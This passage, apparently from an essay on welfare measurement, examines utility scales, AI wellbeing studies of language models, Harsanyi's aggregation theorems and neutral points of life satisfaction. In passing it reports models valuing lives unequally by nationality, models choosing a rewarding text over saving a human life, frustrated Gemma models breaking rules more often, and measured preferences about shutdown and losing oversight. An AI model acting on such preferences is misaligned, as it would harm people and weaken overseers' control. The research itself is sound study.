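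A falling error doesn't rule out curvature, however. Suppose the property holds exactly only after an exponential rescaling with λ = 0.2. For a coin toss between utilities 2 units apart, the original scores would misstate the toss's utility by only about 0.1. Yet over the range from −2 to 2, the rescaling would make a small gain at the top count 2.2 times as much as an equal gain at the bottom. To rule out such curvature, researchers would need to check whether the errors consistently go in one direction, because their average size reflects both curvature and noise.

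### Retraining a model to match a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with more defensible ones. They used a language model to simulate US citizens with profiles drawn from census data, and had six of them vote on each pair of outcomes. They then trained a small Llama model to choose each outcome as often as the simulated citizens did, which raised its agreement with their majority vote from 73.2% to 90.6%.

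This brings back the problem with pooled preferences. If five of six citizens slightly prefer one outcome, training teaches the model to choose it about 83% of the time, even if the sixth would suffer badly. Utilities fitted to the retrained model would then represent how many citizens agreed as how strongly the model prefers the outcome.

### Measuring the wellbeing of the models themselves

Ren, Li and colleagues applied the same method to models' own wellbeing in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). They call what they measure "functional wellbeing" because it concerns whether models behave as if things can go well or badly for them. Mazeika and several other researchers worked on both projects.

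*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers generated more than 300 kinds of conversation, including abuse from users, clerical chores and creative work. They put two transcripts into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part, and asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They did the same with images and audio, tested 56 models, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers. They call the result experienced utility, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for the quality of an experience as someone lives through it.

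For a second measure, the researchers showed the model one conversation and asked how happy it made the model feel, from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Across 42 models, the average correlation between these ratings and the fitted utilities was 0.47, and it was higher for more capable models. In a third test, they gave models a command they could use to end the conversation. Models used it more often in conversations with low utilities, although this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others.

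The study also compared bundles of experiences, and these comparisons suggested that the preferences contain cardinal information. Suppose a model ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*. If it chooses *x* and *z* together over two experiences like *y*, then the utility gap between *x* and *y* must be larger than the gap between *y* and *z*, which comparisons of single experiences could never reveal. The inference assumes that a bundle's utility is the sum of its parts' utilities. This could fail if, for example, an abusive conversation spoils a pleasant one that came before it.

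#### The zero point

Comparisons do not supply a zero point, so finding one takes another kind of evidence. A natural candidate is 4 on the rating scale, which means neither happy nor unhappy. Bundles of experiences could supply another. If a model prefers one experience alone to that experience plus a second, the second counts as negative.

Ren and colleagues report a zero point and publish average scores on either side of it, including these:

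| Type of conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding or debugging | +0.70 |
| Legal or compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| Jailbreak attempt | −1.63 |

The signs of scores near the middle depend on exactly where zero is. Moving it up by 0.15 would make legal work negative, and moving it down by 0.05 would make nonsensical input positive. The zero point also determines whether more conversations are better, much as it affects comparisons between actions that lead to different numbers of people. One creative task and one jailbreak attempt total −0.31, so by this measure the model would be better off with neither. Adding 0.2 to both scores makes the total +0.09.

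Even the ranking of categories depends on more than the order of the individual scores, because each category's score is an average. Conversations in which the model gives life guidance average +0.88, and those in which it provides therapy average +0.75. If the therapy scores vary more, stretching the top of the scale could raise their average above that of life guidance. Checking the individual scores for sorted dominance would show whether any order-preserving rescaling can reverse the two categories.

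### The AI Wellbeing Index

Ren and colleagues compare models using the AI Wellbeing Index, the share of a fixed set of interactions in which the model's experience is not confidently measured as negative. An experience scored −0.5 counts against the model as much as one scored −3 if both measurements are confident enough, and +0.1 counts as much as +3.

The Index therefore passes the rescaling test as long as the zero point moves with the scores. An increasing function keeps every draw on the same side of the zero point, so the probability that an experience is negative does not change, even if we use a different function for each model. This is an advantage because separately fitted utilities have no common unit. Multiplying one model's scores by 3 would triple its average but not change its share. Comparing two models' shares still requires zero to mean the same thing for both.

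The cost is that the Index ignores how good or bad the experiences are. Suppose two models each have ten conversations, and every negative score is a confident one:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Nine at 0.3, one at −2.5 | Seven at 1.5, three at −0.5 |
| Share not confidently negative | 90% | 70% |
| Average score | 0.02 | 0.90 |

P does better on the Index, but Q has the higher average score. For any number k, Q's k lowest scores have a larger sum than P's k lowest, and the same is true of their k highest. So if the two models' scores are in the same units, applying the same increasing concave or convex rescaling to both cannot put P's average ahead.

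A jump at zero could put P ahead of Q, because nine of P's scores are positive and only seven of Q's are. Q's total is 8.8 higher, so the jump would have to be worth more than 4.4 points, which is more than the entire gap between the worst and best conversations. The Index in effect uses the extreme case, in which all that matters is whether a score is above zero.

Because the Index counts an experience against a model only if it is confidently negative, a model that answers less consistently can score higher without having better experiences on average. Suppose "confidently negative" means that at least 90% of the experience's utility distribution lies below zero. An experience with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 counts against the model, since 95% of its distribution is below zero. If less consistent answers raise the standard deviation to 0.6 and the mean stays the same,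 only 80% is below zero and the experience no longer counts.

This could affect one of Ren and colleagues' main findings, that larger models are consistently less happy than smaller ones from the same family. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* adds that, of the frontier models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest functional wellbeing and Grok 4.20 the highest. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models also tend to have firmer preferences, so confidence might explain part of the difference within families. Publishing the share of experiences with a negative mean, regardless of how uncertain that mean is, would help distinguish lower wellbeing from greater confidence.

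### Whether the scores measure how anything feels

Ren and colleagues do not claim that current models are conscious. They argue that the measurements would help identify suffering if models have morally relevant experiences, and would still describe useful patterns in behaviour if they do not. Williams also sets consciousness aside, but doubts that the study has found even a functional equivalent of pleasure and pain.

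A model can give consistent answers without having anything like a feeling. It could have learned which conversations people would find upsetting, or it could be playing a character who has feelings. Asking which experience made it happier assumes that one of them did, and may prompt it to play that character. Utilities fitted to such answers would be coherent and might even pass the gamble test, but they would measure the model's beliefs about what upsets people or the character it is playing. No rescaling test could detect this, because these tests only examine whether a verdict depends on the spacing between utilities.

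The command for ending conversations is harder to explain away, since it involves an action. But Williams suggests that a model may have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this leads it both to end conversations about them and to report that they made it sad. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict preferences from the internal activity of 12 models. The probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted to the choices (82.9% against 84.6%). The researchers did not, however, change that activity to test whether a model would then leave a conversation it would otherwise continue.

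Williams points to later work by Gilg and colleagues that did intervene in this way, on choices between tasks. Pushing activity along a preference direction changed Gemma 3 27B's choices but had no effect in a larger Qwen model. Williams concludes that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out functional pleasure and pain.

Ren and colleagues trained text and images, which they call euphorics, so that models would choose them in forced-choice comparisons. The euphorics also raised the models' self-reported happiness and made their responses more positive, which the researchers take as evidence that the measures share a common cause. But models also preferred inputs about cozy afternoons to curing cancer and, in contrived settings, chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. Someone who added such utilities to human welfare scores would need strong evidence about both the scale and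 what it measures before acting on the total.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about measurement. It proposes accepting a claim about functional welfare only if several measures agree, if the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the situation that caused it, and if models fine-tuned to change the state still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. In its preliminary experiments, repeatedly rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers raised several indicators of frustration and made the model more likely to break rules. This kind of evidence helps show that a score tracks something real, but not that a change from 1 to 2 matters as much as a change from 2 to 3. *AI Welfare Is Bullshit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes much further than Williams, arguing that current welfare measurements are disconnected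 from the truth and should not decide how people oversee or release AI systems.

### Asking the same question in a different way

A rescaling test assumes that the scores at least have the right order. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, examined whether the order itself depends on how researchers ask. Hung put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations, to eight models in five formats:

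- a forced choice, in the wording from *Utility Engineering*
- a prediction of which option the model would choose
- two tests that offered points for an option with an increasingly severe cost and recorded when the model stopped taking them, one describing the cost in numbers and the other in words
- a direct request for an exchange rate

Hung then split the differences between models' preferences into a part that stayed the same across formats and a part that changed with the format. The part that changed made up 87.6% of the total. In simulations where the format had no effect, its share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

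Results from forced choices and predicted choices had a correlation of 0.99. But results from forced choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with those from the test that described costs in numbers, and −0.29 with those from the test that used words. Different spacing cannot explain a negative correlation, because two sets of scores with the same order always correlate positively, so the order of some outcomes must have differed between formats. Hung warns that a mistake in the verbal test's wording could have produced the negative correlation, but that would not explain the correlation of 0.01.

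Only five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis, which excluded Claude. All the outcomes also concern the model's own situation, and a set that included kayaks and asteroid impacts would probably produce more agreement. One preference, whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight, was largely consistent across formats. Hung estimates that measuring a model's preferences over all 15 outcomes with conventional reliability would take about 38 formats. An earlier study, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), likewise found that models' stated preferences often matched their behavior, but that in one experiment their responses generally changed when the researchers altered the questions.

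Exchange rates seem especially sensitive. When Hung asked for them directly, Claude answered exactly zero to every scorable question and Gemini did so 96% of the time, so these answers gave almost no basis for comparing outcomes. Hung also cites a study by Trhlik and colleagues in which changing a model's deployment context altered its exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten American lives per Japanese life into about 4 or about 25. The lives would still count unequally, but the ranking of programmes that save different numbers of people in the two countries could easily reverse.

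## Gambles and common yardsticks: attempts to fix the scale

A flipped verdict rests on an arbitrary choice of scale only if nothing makes one scale better than the others. People could once say only which of two objects was hotter, so any temperature scale that preserved that order worked equally well. Thermometry later ruled out most of those scales. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's suggestion that utility was in a similar position.

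### How gambles fix a scale

Suppose Ann's situation could score 1, 4 or 9. We offer her a choice between the 4 for certain and a gamble that gives her the 9 with probability *p* and the 1 otherwise, and we adjust *p* until she is indifferent. If we set the utility of the 1 to 0 and of the 9 to 1, the utility of the 4 is that value of *p*. The raw scores predict 37.5%, because 4 is three-eighths of the way from 1 to 9. Their square roots predict 50% and their logarithms 63%, so Ann's answer is evidence about how to space the scores.

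Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility scale of this kind exists if a person's ranking of gambles meets a few axioms. The person must be able to rank any two gambles, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Tiny changes in probability must not cause sudden jumps in the ranking, and mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change which of them the person prefers. The scale is unique up to an affine rescaling. As with the language models' gambles, any other rescaling would make the utility of some gambles differ from the average utility of their outcomes.

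### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that gambles also justify adding utilities across people. His Aggregation Theorem, as Greaves sets it out, assumes that each person's ranking of gambles, by how good they are for that person, obeys the axioms, and that the overall ranking does too. It also assumes that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is strictly better for someone. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights.

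In outline, the proof starts from the premise that two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. Overall value therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two gambles averages both each person's expected utility and the overall values. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

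Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem starts from an observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society. If this observer maximises expected utility, they prefer the society with the highest average utility. John Rawls imagined a similar choice but thought people would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position.

The weights remain a problem because Ann's choices between gambles cannot show whether her gains are larger than Bob's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a version of the theorem for infinite populations cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has a cardinal meaning. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) proposes a rule that derives unique weights from people's preferences over gambles alone. But other rules derive different weights from the same preferences, so an analyst must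 still defend the choice of rule.

### Whether gambles measure welfare

Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi's theorem is about the utilities that explain people's choices between gambles, which might not measure their welfare. Suppose three people's welfare is correctly measured as 9, 2 and 1 under action A and 4, 4 and 3 under action B. If they are cautious, and would take a certain 4 over a gamble between 9 and 1 unless they had at least an even chance of the 9, their gamble utilities could be the square roots of their welfare. Harsanyi's sum would then favour B, although A produces more total welfare.

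The axioms concern only the ranking of gambles. The average utility of a gamble's outcomes represents that ranking conveniently, but the square of that average would represent it just as well if no average is negative. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers replies by the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse. He concedes that one identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but denies that it gives a compelling ethical reason to treat the utilities as cardinal. Another reply, by Broome, succeeds only by also assuming facts about how strongly people prefer things.

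Harsanyi replied that if Sen accepted that good policies maximise a sum of gamble utilities, then refusing to call those utilities welfare was a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends him by arguing that "welfare" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. Similarly, calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another could mean that it has twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage does not determine which. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning and then proved something about it. Greaves accepts the separate objection about weights.

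A developer could follow Harsanyi by defining welfare through people's choices between gambles and collecting data on those choices. Given that definition, the scale would rest on evidence. But someone who thinks pain has a felt intensity independent of attitudes to risk could reasonably say that the developer had measured something else.

### Gambles over life satisfaction

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used gambles to measure how people value different levels of life satisfaction. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and party, and lost three responses to dropped connections. They described five imaginary people, ranging from someone who loved their job, family and sport to someone too ill to work, always lonely and often unable to pay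 the bills. Participants rated how satisfied each would be with life, from 0 to 10, and the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Some participants gave these ratings before the gambles and others afterwards, but the order made no systematic difference.

In each main gamble, participants chose between having one of these lives for certain and taking a gamble that would give them either the next better life or the next worse one. The chance of the worse life started at 1 in 2. If a participant refused the gamble, that chance fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and eventually 1 in a million. Some questions concerned a medical decision about the participant's own life. Others asked participants to choose, as a policymaker, between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. The instructions added that the policy would also affect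 the participant, who did not yet know whether it would be for better or worse.

If someone is indifferent when the worse life has probability *p*, the step down counts (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as the step up. In choices for oneself, the median ratio was 2.2 at every level. In policy choices, it was 6.1 when all outcomes were lives and 30.6 when the worse outcome was death. When gambles with death were excluded, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality between people. 73% of participants were more averse to inequality than to risk. Neither aversion was related to their politics.

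The medians are less precise than they look. Someone who refuses a 1 in 2 chance but accepts a 1 in 5 chance could have any ratio between 1 and 4. Cooper and colleagues took the midpoint of the two probabilities on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2.2. The same method gives 6.1 for any ratio between 4 and 9.

#### Applying the curves to two actions

Suppose action A would leave three people with life satisfaction of 10, 10 and 4, and action B would leave all three at 6. We can build a rough curve from the median ratio for choices about oneself. The step from 8 to 10 counts as 1, the step from 6 to 8 as 2.2, the step from 4 to 6 as 2.2², and the step from 2 to 4 as 2.2³. The table rescales the curve so that a life at 2 scores 0 and a life at 10 scores 100.

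| Curve | Value of a life at 4 | Value of a life at 6 | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25 | 50 | 225 | 150 |
| Choices for oneself (ratio 2.2) | 57 | 83 | 257 | 249 |
| Policy choices (ratio 6.1) | 84 | 97 | 284 | 292 |
| Policy choices, corrected for probability weighting (ratio 2.4) | 61 | 86 | 261 | 257 |

A still has the higher total under the curve for choices about oneself, but B does under the curve for policy choices. The totals are equal at a ratio of about 2.73, so B has the higher total at every ratio from 4 to 9, while between 1 and 4 the result depends on the ratio.

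The last row adjusts for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities. If participants overreact to a 14% chance of a bad outcome, some of the apparent curvature comes from how they treat probabilities. Cooper and colleagues tested this with weights from a 1999 study by Gonzalez and Wu. Applying that study's weights for a typical participant reduces the policy ratio from 6.1 to about 2.4, which puts A ahead again. Cooper and colleagues warn that the choice to treat risk aversion as a bias or as a legitimate preference can drastically change what a policymaker or an AI system recommends.

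The verdict for 9, 2, 1 over 4, 4, 3 flips with much less curvature. If these are life satisfaction scores, the break-even curvature of −0.056 means that each two-point step is worth 1.12 times as much as the next one up. Someone who valued the steps this way would just be willing to accept a gamble with a 53% chance of gaining two points and a 47% chance of losing two. On exponential curves, B (4, 4, 3) wins for anyone more cautious than this.

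Cooper and colleagues also applied the curves to the UK, where average life satisfaction was 7.45. They calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. This level was 6.99 with the average curve for personal choices and 5.69 with the median curve for policy choices. Correcting for typical probability weighting reduced the gaps between these levels and the actual average to 0.30–0.74 points.

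The difference between the two kinds of choice makes it hard to read the curves as measurements of welfare, because a step from 4 to 6 should add the same amount of welfare whether it happens to the participant or to someone else. The extra caution in policy choices may reflect concern for fairness, or uncertainty about what other people would want. An analyst who treated the policy curve as a measure of welfare and then gave extra weight to the worse off could count the same concern for fairness twice.

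### A common unit for everyone

To compare people's utilities, we could measure them all against something outside the people themselves. The August 2026 paper *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* begins with two goods, say bread and coal. Each person's utility is the number of loaves they have plus the value they place on their coal, so one more loaf raises anyone's utility by one. If Ann would give up three loaves for a sack of coal and Bob would give up only one, the sack adds 3 to total utility if Ann gets it and 1 if Bob does.

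The general version replaces the loaf with any transformation of the social state that comes in amounts, so that applying two units and then three has the same effect as applying five. The transformation is a common unit if applying *t* units raises everyone's utility by *t*. We can define the transformation without knowing what anyone prefers, and choosing it as the common unit fixes each person's utilities up to an added constant. If we then took logarithms of the utilities, or doubled one person's, applying *t* units would no longer raise everyone's utility by *t*.

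Several units may qualify, and they can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the numbers in A (9, 2, 1) and B (4, 4, 3) are loaves of bread, and each person cares only about their own. One more loaf for everyone is a valid unit, and adding up loaves favours A. The same percentage increase in everyone's bread is also valid. It raises the logarithm of each person's bread by the same amount, so the utilities to add are the logarithms, and their sum favours B.

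The paper acknowledges that choosing between valid units requires further economic or ethical considerations. Fewer units are valid when many people have different preferences over the same goods, and none are valid if society reaches a state from which no change would benefit everyone.

An example about taxes shows that the choice can change the verdict. Three households spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their budgets on the first of two goods. The third household has an income of 2 and the others have 1 each. A government can raise the same revenue, to a first approximation, by taxing either good. If we measure losses in money at fixed reference prices, taxing the first good does more harm, 1.55 against 1.31. If we take logarithms of the households' money measures before adding, taxing the second good does more harm, 0.88 against 0.65.

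The paper prefers the second verdict because the logarithms share a unit (the same percentage increase in everything a household consumes), while the money measures have no common unit. But this unit counts a 1% loss equally for rich and poor households, which is itself an ethical choice. A common unit makes the sum internally consistent, and the paper explicitly does not claim that its utilities measure what people feel.

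The choice of unit also explains how three theories about gambles differ. If the unit is a shift of a fixed amount of probability from worse prizes to better ones, the result is a weighted sum of gamble utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If the shift is only from the very worst prize to the very best, the weights give everyone's utilities the same range. If the unit is a fixed percentage increase in a gamble's distance from the worst prize, the result is a sum of logarithms, which ranks options the same way as the product of people's utilities.

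### Giving everyone the same range

Relative utilitarianism sets the utility of each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1, then adds the utilities across people. Brandl recounts a 1999 proof by Dhillon and Mertens that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms that are roughly weaker versions of Arrow's (*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, 2020). He extends the result to people who disagree about probabilities, with a rule that averages their beliefs and adds their normalised utilities.

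Normalisation removes arbitrary differences in units, but also real differences in how much people have at stake. In the college-admissions example, eight high-income students each got a utility of 3 from essay tips and 1 from Pell Grant information, while two low-income students each got 0 from the tips and 10 from the Pell Grant information, so the Pell Grant answer had the higher total. After normalisation, essay tips win by 8 to 2, because a gain of 2 for a high-income student now counts as much as a gain of 10 for a low-income student.

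The result also depends on which options set the ends of each range. Suppose we add an answer that gives high-income students −17 and low-income students 0. Each high-income student's range grows from 2 to 20, so the Pell Grant answer is now worth 0.9 to them instead of 0. The Pell Grant answer then beats essay tips by 9.2 to 8, even though the new answer has the lowest total. Using the best and worst lives anyone could lead as the ends would make them more stable, but we would then have to say what those lives are and why everyone's range between them contains the same amount of welfare.

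### Taking happiness ratings at face value

Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, argues that happiness ratings may already be on a common scale. People who answer a survey want the researchers to understand them, but they cannot consult each other about what a 7 means. Plant compares this to meeting a stranger in New York without arranging a time or place, where the most common choice is Grand Central Station at noon. Plant suggests that the obvious way to use a happiness scale is to make the steps equal and let 0 and 10 stand for the least and most happy that anyone actually is. A curved scale would be harder to coordinate on because there are infinitely many curves to choose from.

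For ratings to be comparable in this way, people must feel happiness in units of intensity and report it in equal steps. The ends of the scale must also mean the same thing at different times and to different people.

Besides evidence that people space their answers fairly evenly, Plant cites a study that measured people's mood twice, a week apart. Their scores changed by about the same number of points whether they were happy or unhappy. If each point represented twice as much happiness as the one below, the mood of someone at 8 would have to vary about 32 times as much as that of someone at 3, which Plant considers implausible. Plant thinks Bond and Lang's reversals also need implausible assumptions, which allow people who give the same top answer to differ enormously in happiness.

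A weaker point in the argument is the claim that the ends of the scale mean the same thing to everyone. Respondents may know too little about other people's extremes and use their own best and worst experiences instead. Plant acknowledges that ratings would then not be comparable between people.

Plant's thesis is about how much happiness a point represents and leaves open how much that happiness is worth. It is compatible with Cooper and colleagues' results, since people could report their happiness in equal steps and still refuse to gamble with it at even odds. But it gives little support to scores learned from comparisons. Someone who only chooses the more pleasant of two scenarios never sees the numerical scale, so they can't follow a convention about its spacing.

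### Where zero is

Even perfectly even steps do not determine the zero point of life satisfaction, also called the neutral point, which matters when a policy saves or creates lives. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates on a scale from 0 to 10, including these:

| What the survey asked about | Estimate | Participants |
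|---|---|---|
| The level at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| The level at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| The lowest acceptable level for living another year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

The eight estimates average 2.82. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions asked. The same pilot survey produced the estimates of 1.26 and 5.30; it asked some people when life stops being worth living and others where satisfaction turns into dissatisfaction.

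Dupret and Plant consider someone who would live another 30 years at a satisfaction of 7. With a neutral point of 5, saving them is worth 30 × (7 − 5) = 60 points of satisfaction for a year. With a neutral point of 2, it is worth 150. If the same money could instead raise 100 people's satisfaction by one point for a year, that would be worth 100. Saving the life is therefore better only if the neutral point is below about 3.67, and survey estimates fall on both sides of that value.

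Setting the neutral point at 5, the middle of the scale, seems principled but implies that extending the lives of the many people below 5 would be bad for them. Setting it at 0 implies that even a life of constant agony could not be bad. Dupret and Plant suggest that where the neutral point belongs depends on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, the point where someone is neither happy nor unhappy is a natural zero. If it is life satisfaction, people may be entitled to decide for themselves when life is worth continuing, and averaging their answers makes more sense.

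### When the logarithm expresses a moral view

Suppose two critics reject the verdict for 9, 2, 1 over 4, 4, 3. Both rank the actions by summing the logarithms of the scores instead, which favours 4, 4, 3. The first critic thinks the model exaggerates how much better a 9 is than a 4. The second is a prioritarian, who accepts the scores as accurate but gives extra weight to gains for worse-off people.

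Their disagreement appears when a choice affects only one person. Suppose someone could have a welfare of 4 for certain or a coin toss between 9 and 1. The first critic compares the average logarithm of the coin toss, 1.10, with the logarithm of 4, 1.39, and concludes that the certain 4 is better for that person. If expected welfare measures how good a gamble is for someone, the prioritarian must say the coin toss is better for them, because its average is 5.

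A prioritarian who takes the logarithm of each outcome before averaging ranks the certain 4 above the coin toss, even though the coin toss is better for the only person affected. Averaging first and then taking the logarithm avoids this, but across several people the overall ranking can violate the axioms of expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem implies that prioritarians must give up either those axioms or the condition that an option is better overall when it is better for everyone affected.

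The two critics' objections need different responses. Gambles, repeated choices or response times could show that the first critic is right about the spacing, in which case the developer should correct the model's scores and add them normally. No such evidence would resolve the second critic's objection, which is to adding accurate scores with equal weight. For that, the developer should leave the scores alone and apply the moral weighting as a separate step, so that people can see it and argue about it. Building the logarithm into the scores instead would also make the system too cautious in choices that affect one person. Where a verdict has generalised Lorenz dominance, no concave function can reverse it, so the developer does not need to decide which critic is right.

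To tell the critics apart, we need a measure of welfare that does not depend on either view. Anyone who believes in felt intensities has one in principle. But if Greaves is right that the meaning of "welfare" can leave unsettled how far apart welfare levels are, some disputes between a utilitarian who adds square roots and a prioritarian who takes the square roots of welfare may be about which numbers to call welfare.

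### Learning the curvature from past decisions

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues) proposes inferring a policymaker's moral weighting from past decisions. It assumes the policymaker ranks actions by a power mean, which raises each person's utility to a power *p*, averages the results and raises the average to the power 1/*p*. With equal weights, *p* = 1 ranks actions by the sum of utilities. The ranking approaches ranking by the product of utilities as *p* approaches 0, and ranking by the lowest utility as *p* becomes very negative.

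In one of their examples, an action gives two people 3 and 0 while another gives them 1 and 1. The first action has the higher sum and the second has the higher minimum, and the ranking switches at a *p* of about 0.63. For 9, 2, 1 against 4, 4, 3, it switches at about 0.77. If we inferred from an official's past decisions that their *p* was 0.5, we could predict that they would choose 4, 4, 3.

Pardeshi and colleagues proved that the number of decisions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if we already know each person's weight. If we also have to learn the weights, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. They tested the method with utilities from an earlier project on allocating food donations that modelled the preferences of 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff. They simulated a policymaker with a known *p* and tried to recover *p*. The estimates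 were more accurate with more data and less noise, but varied more when the data included only which of two actions the policymaker preferred.

The method assumes the utilities are correct, so an error in the scale can look like a moral view. Suppose officials choose the action with the most total welfare, but a model outputs the square of each person's welfare. The decisions then fit *p* = 0.5, because taking square roots undoes the squares. The officials would appear to favour the worse off, although they only added up welfare.
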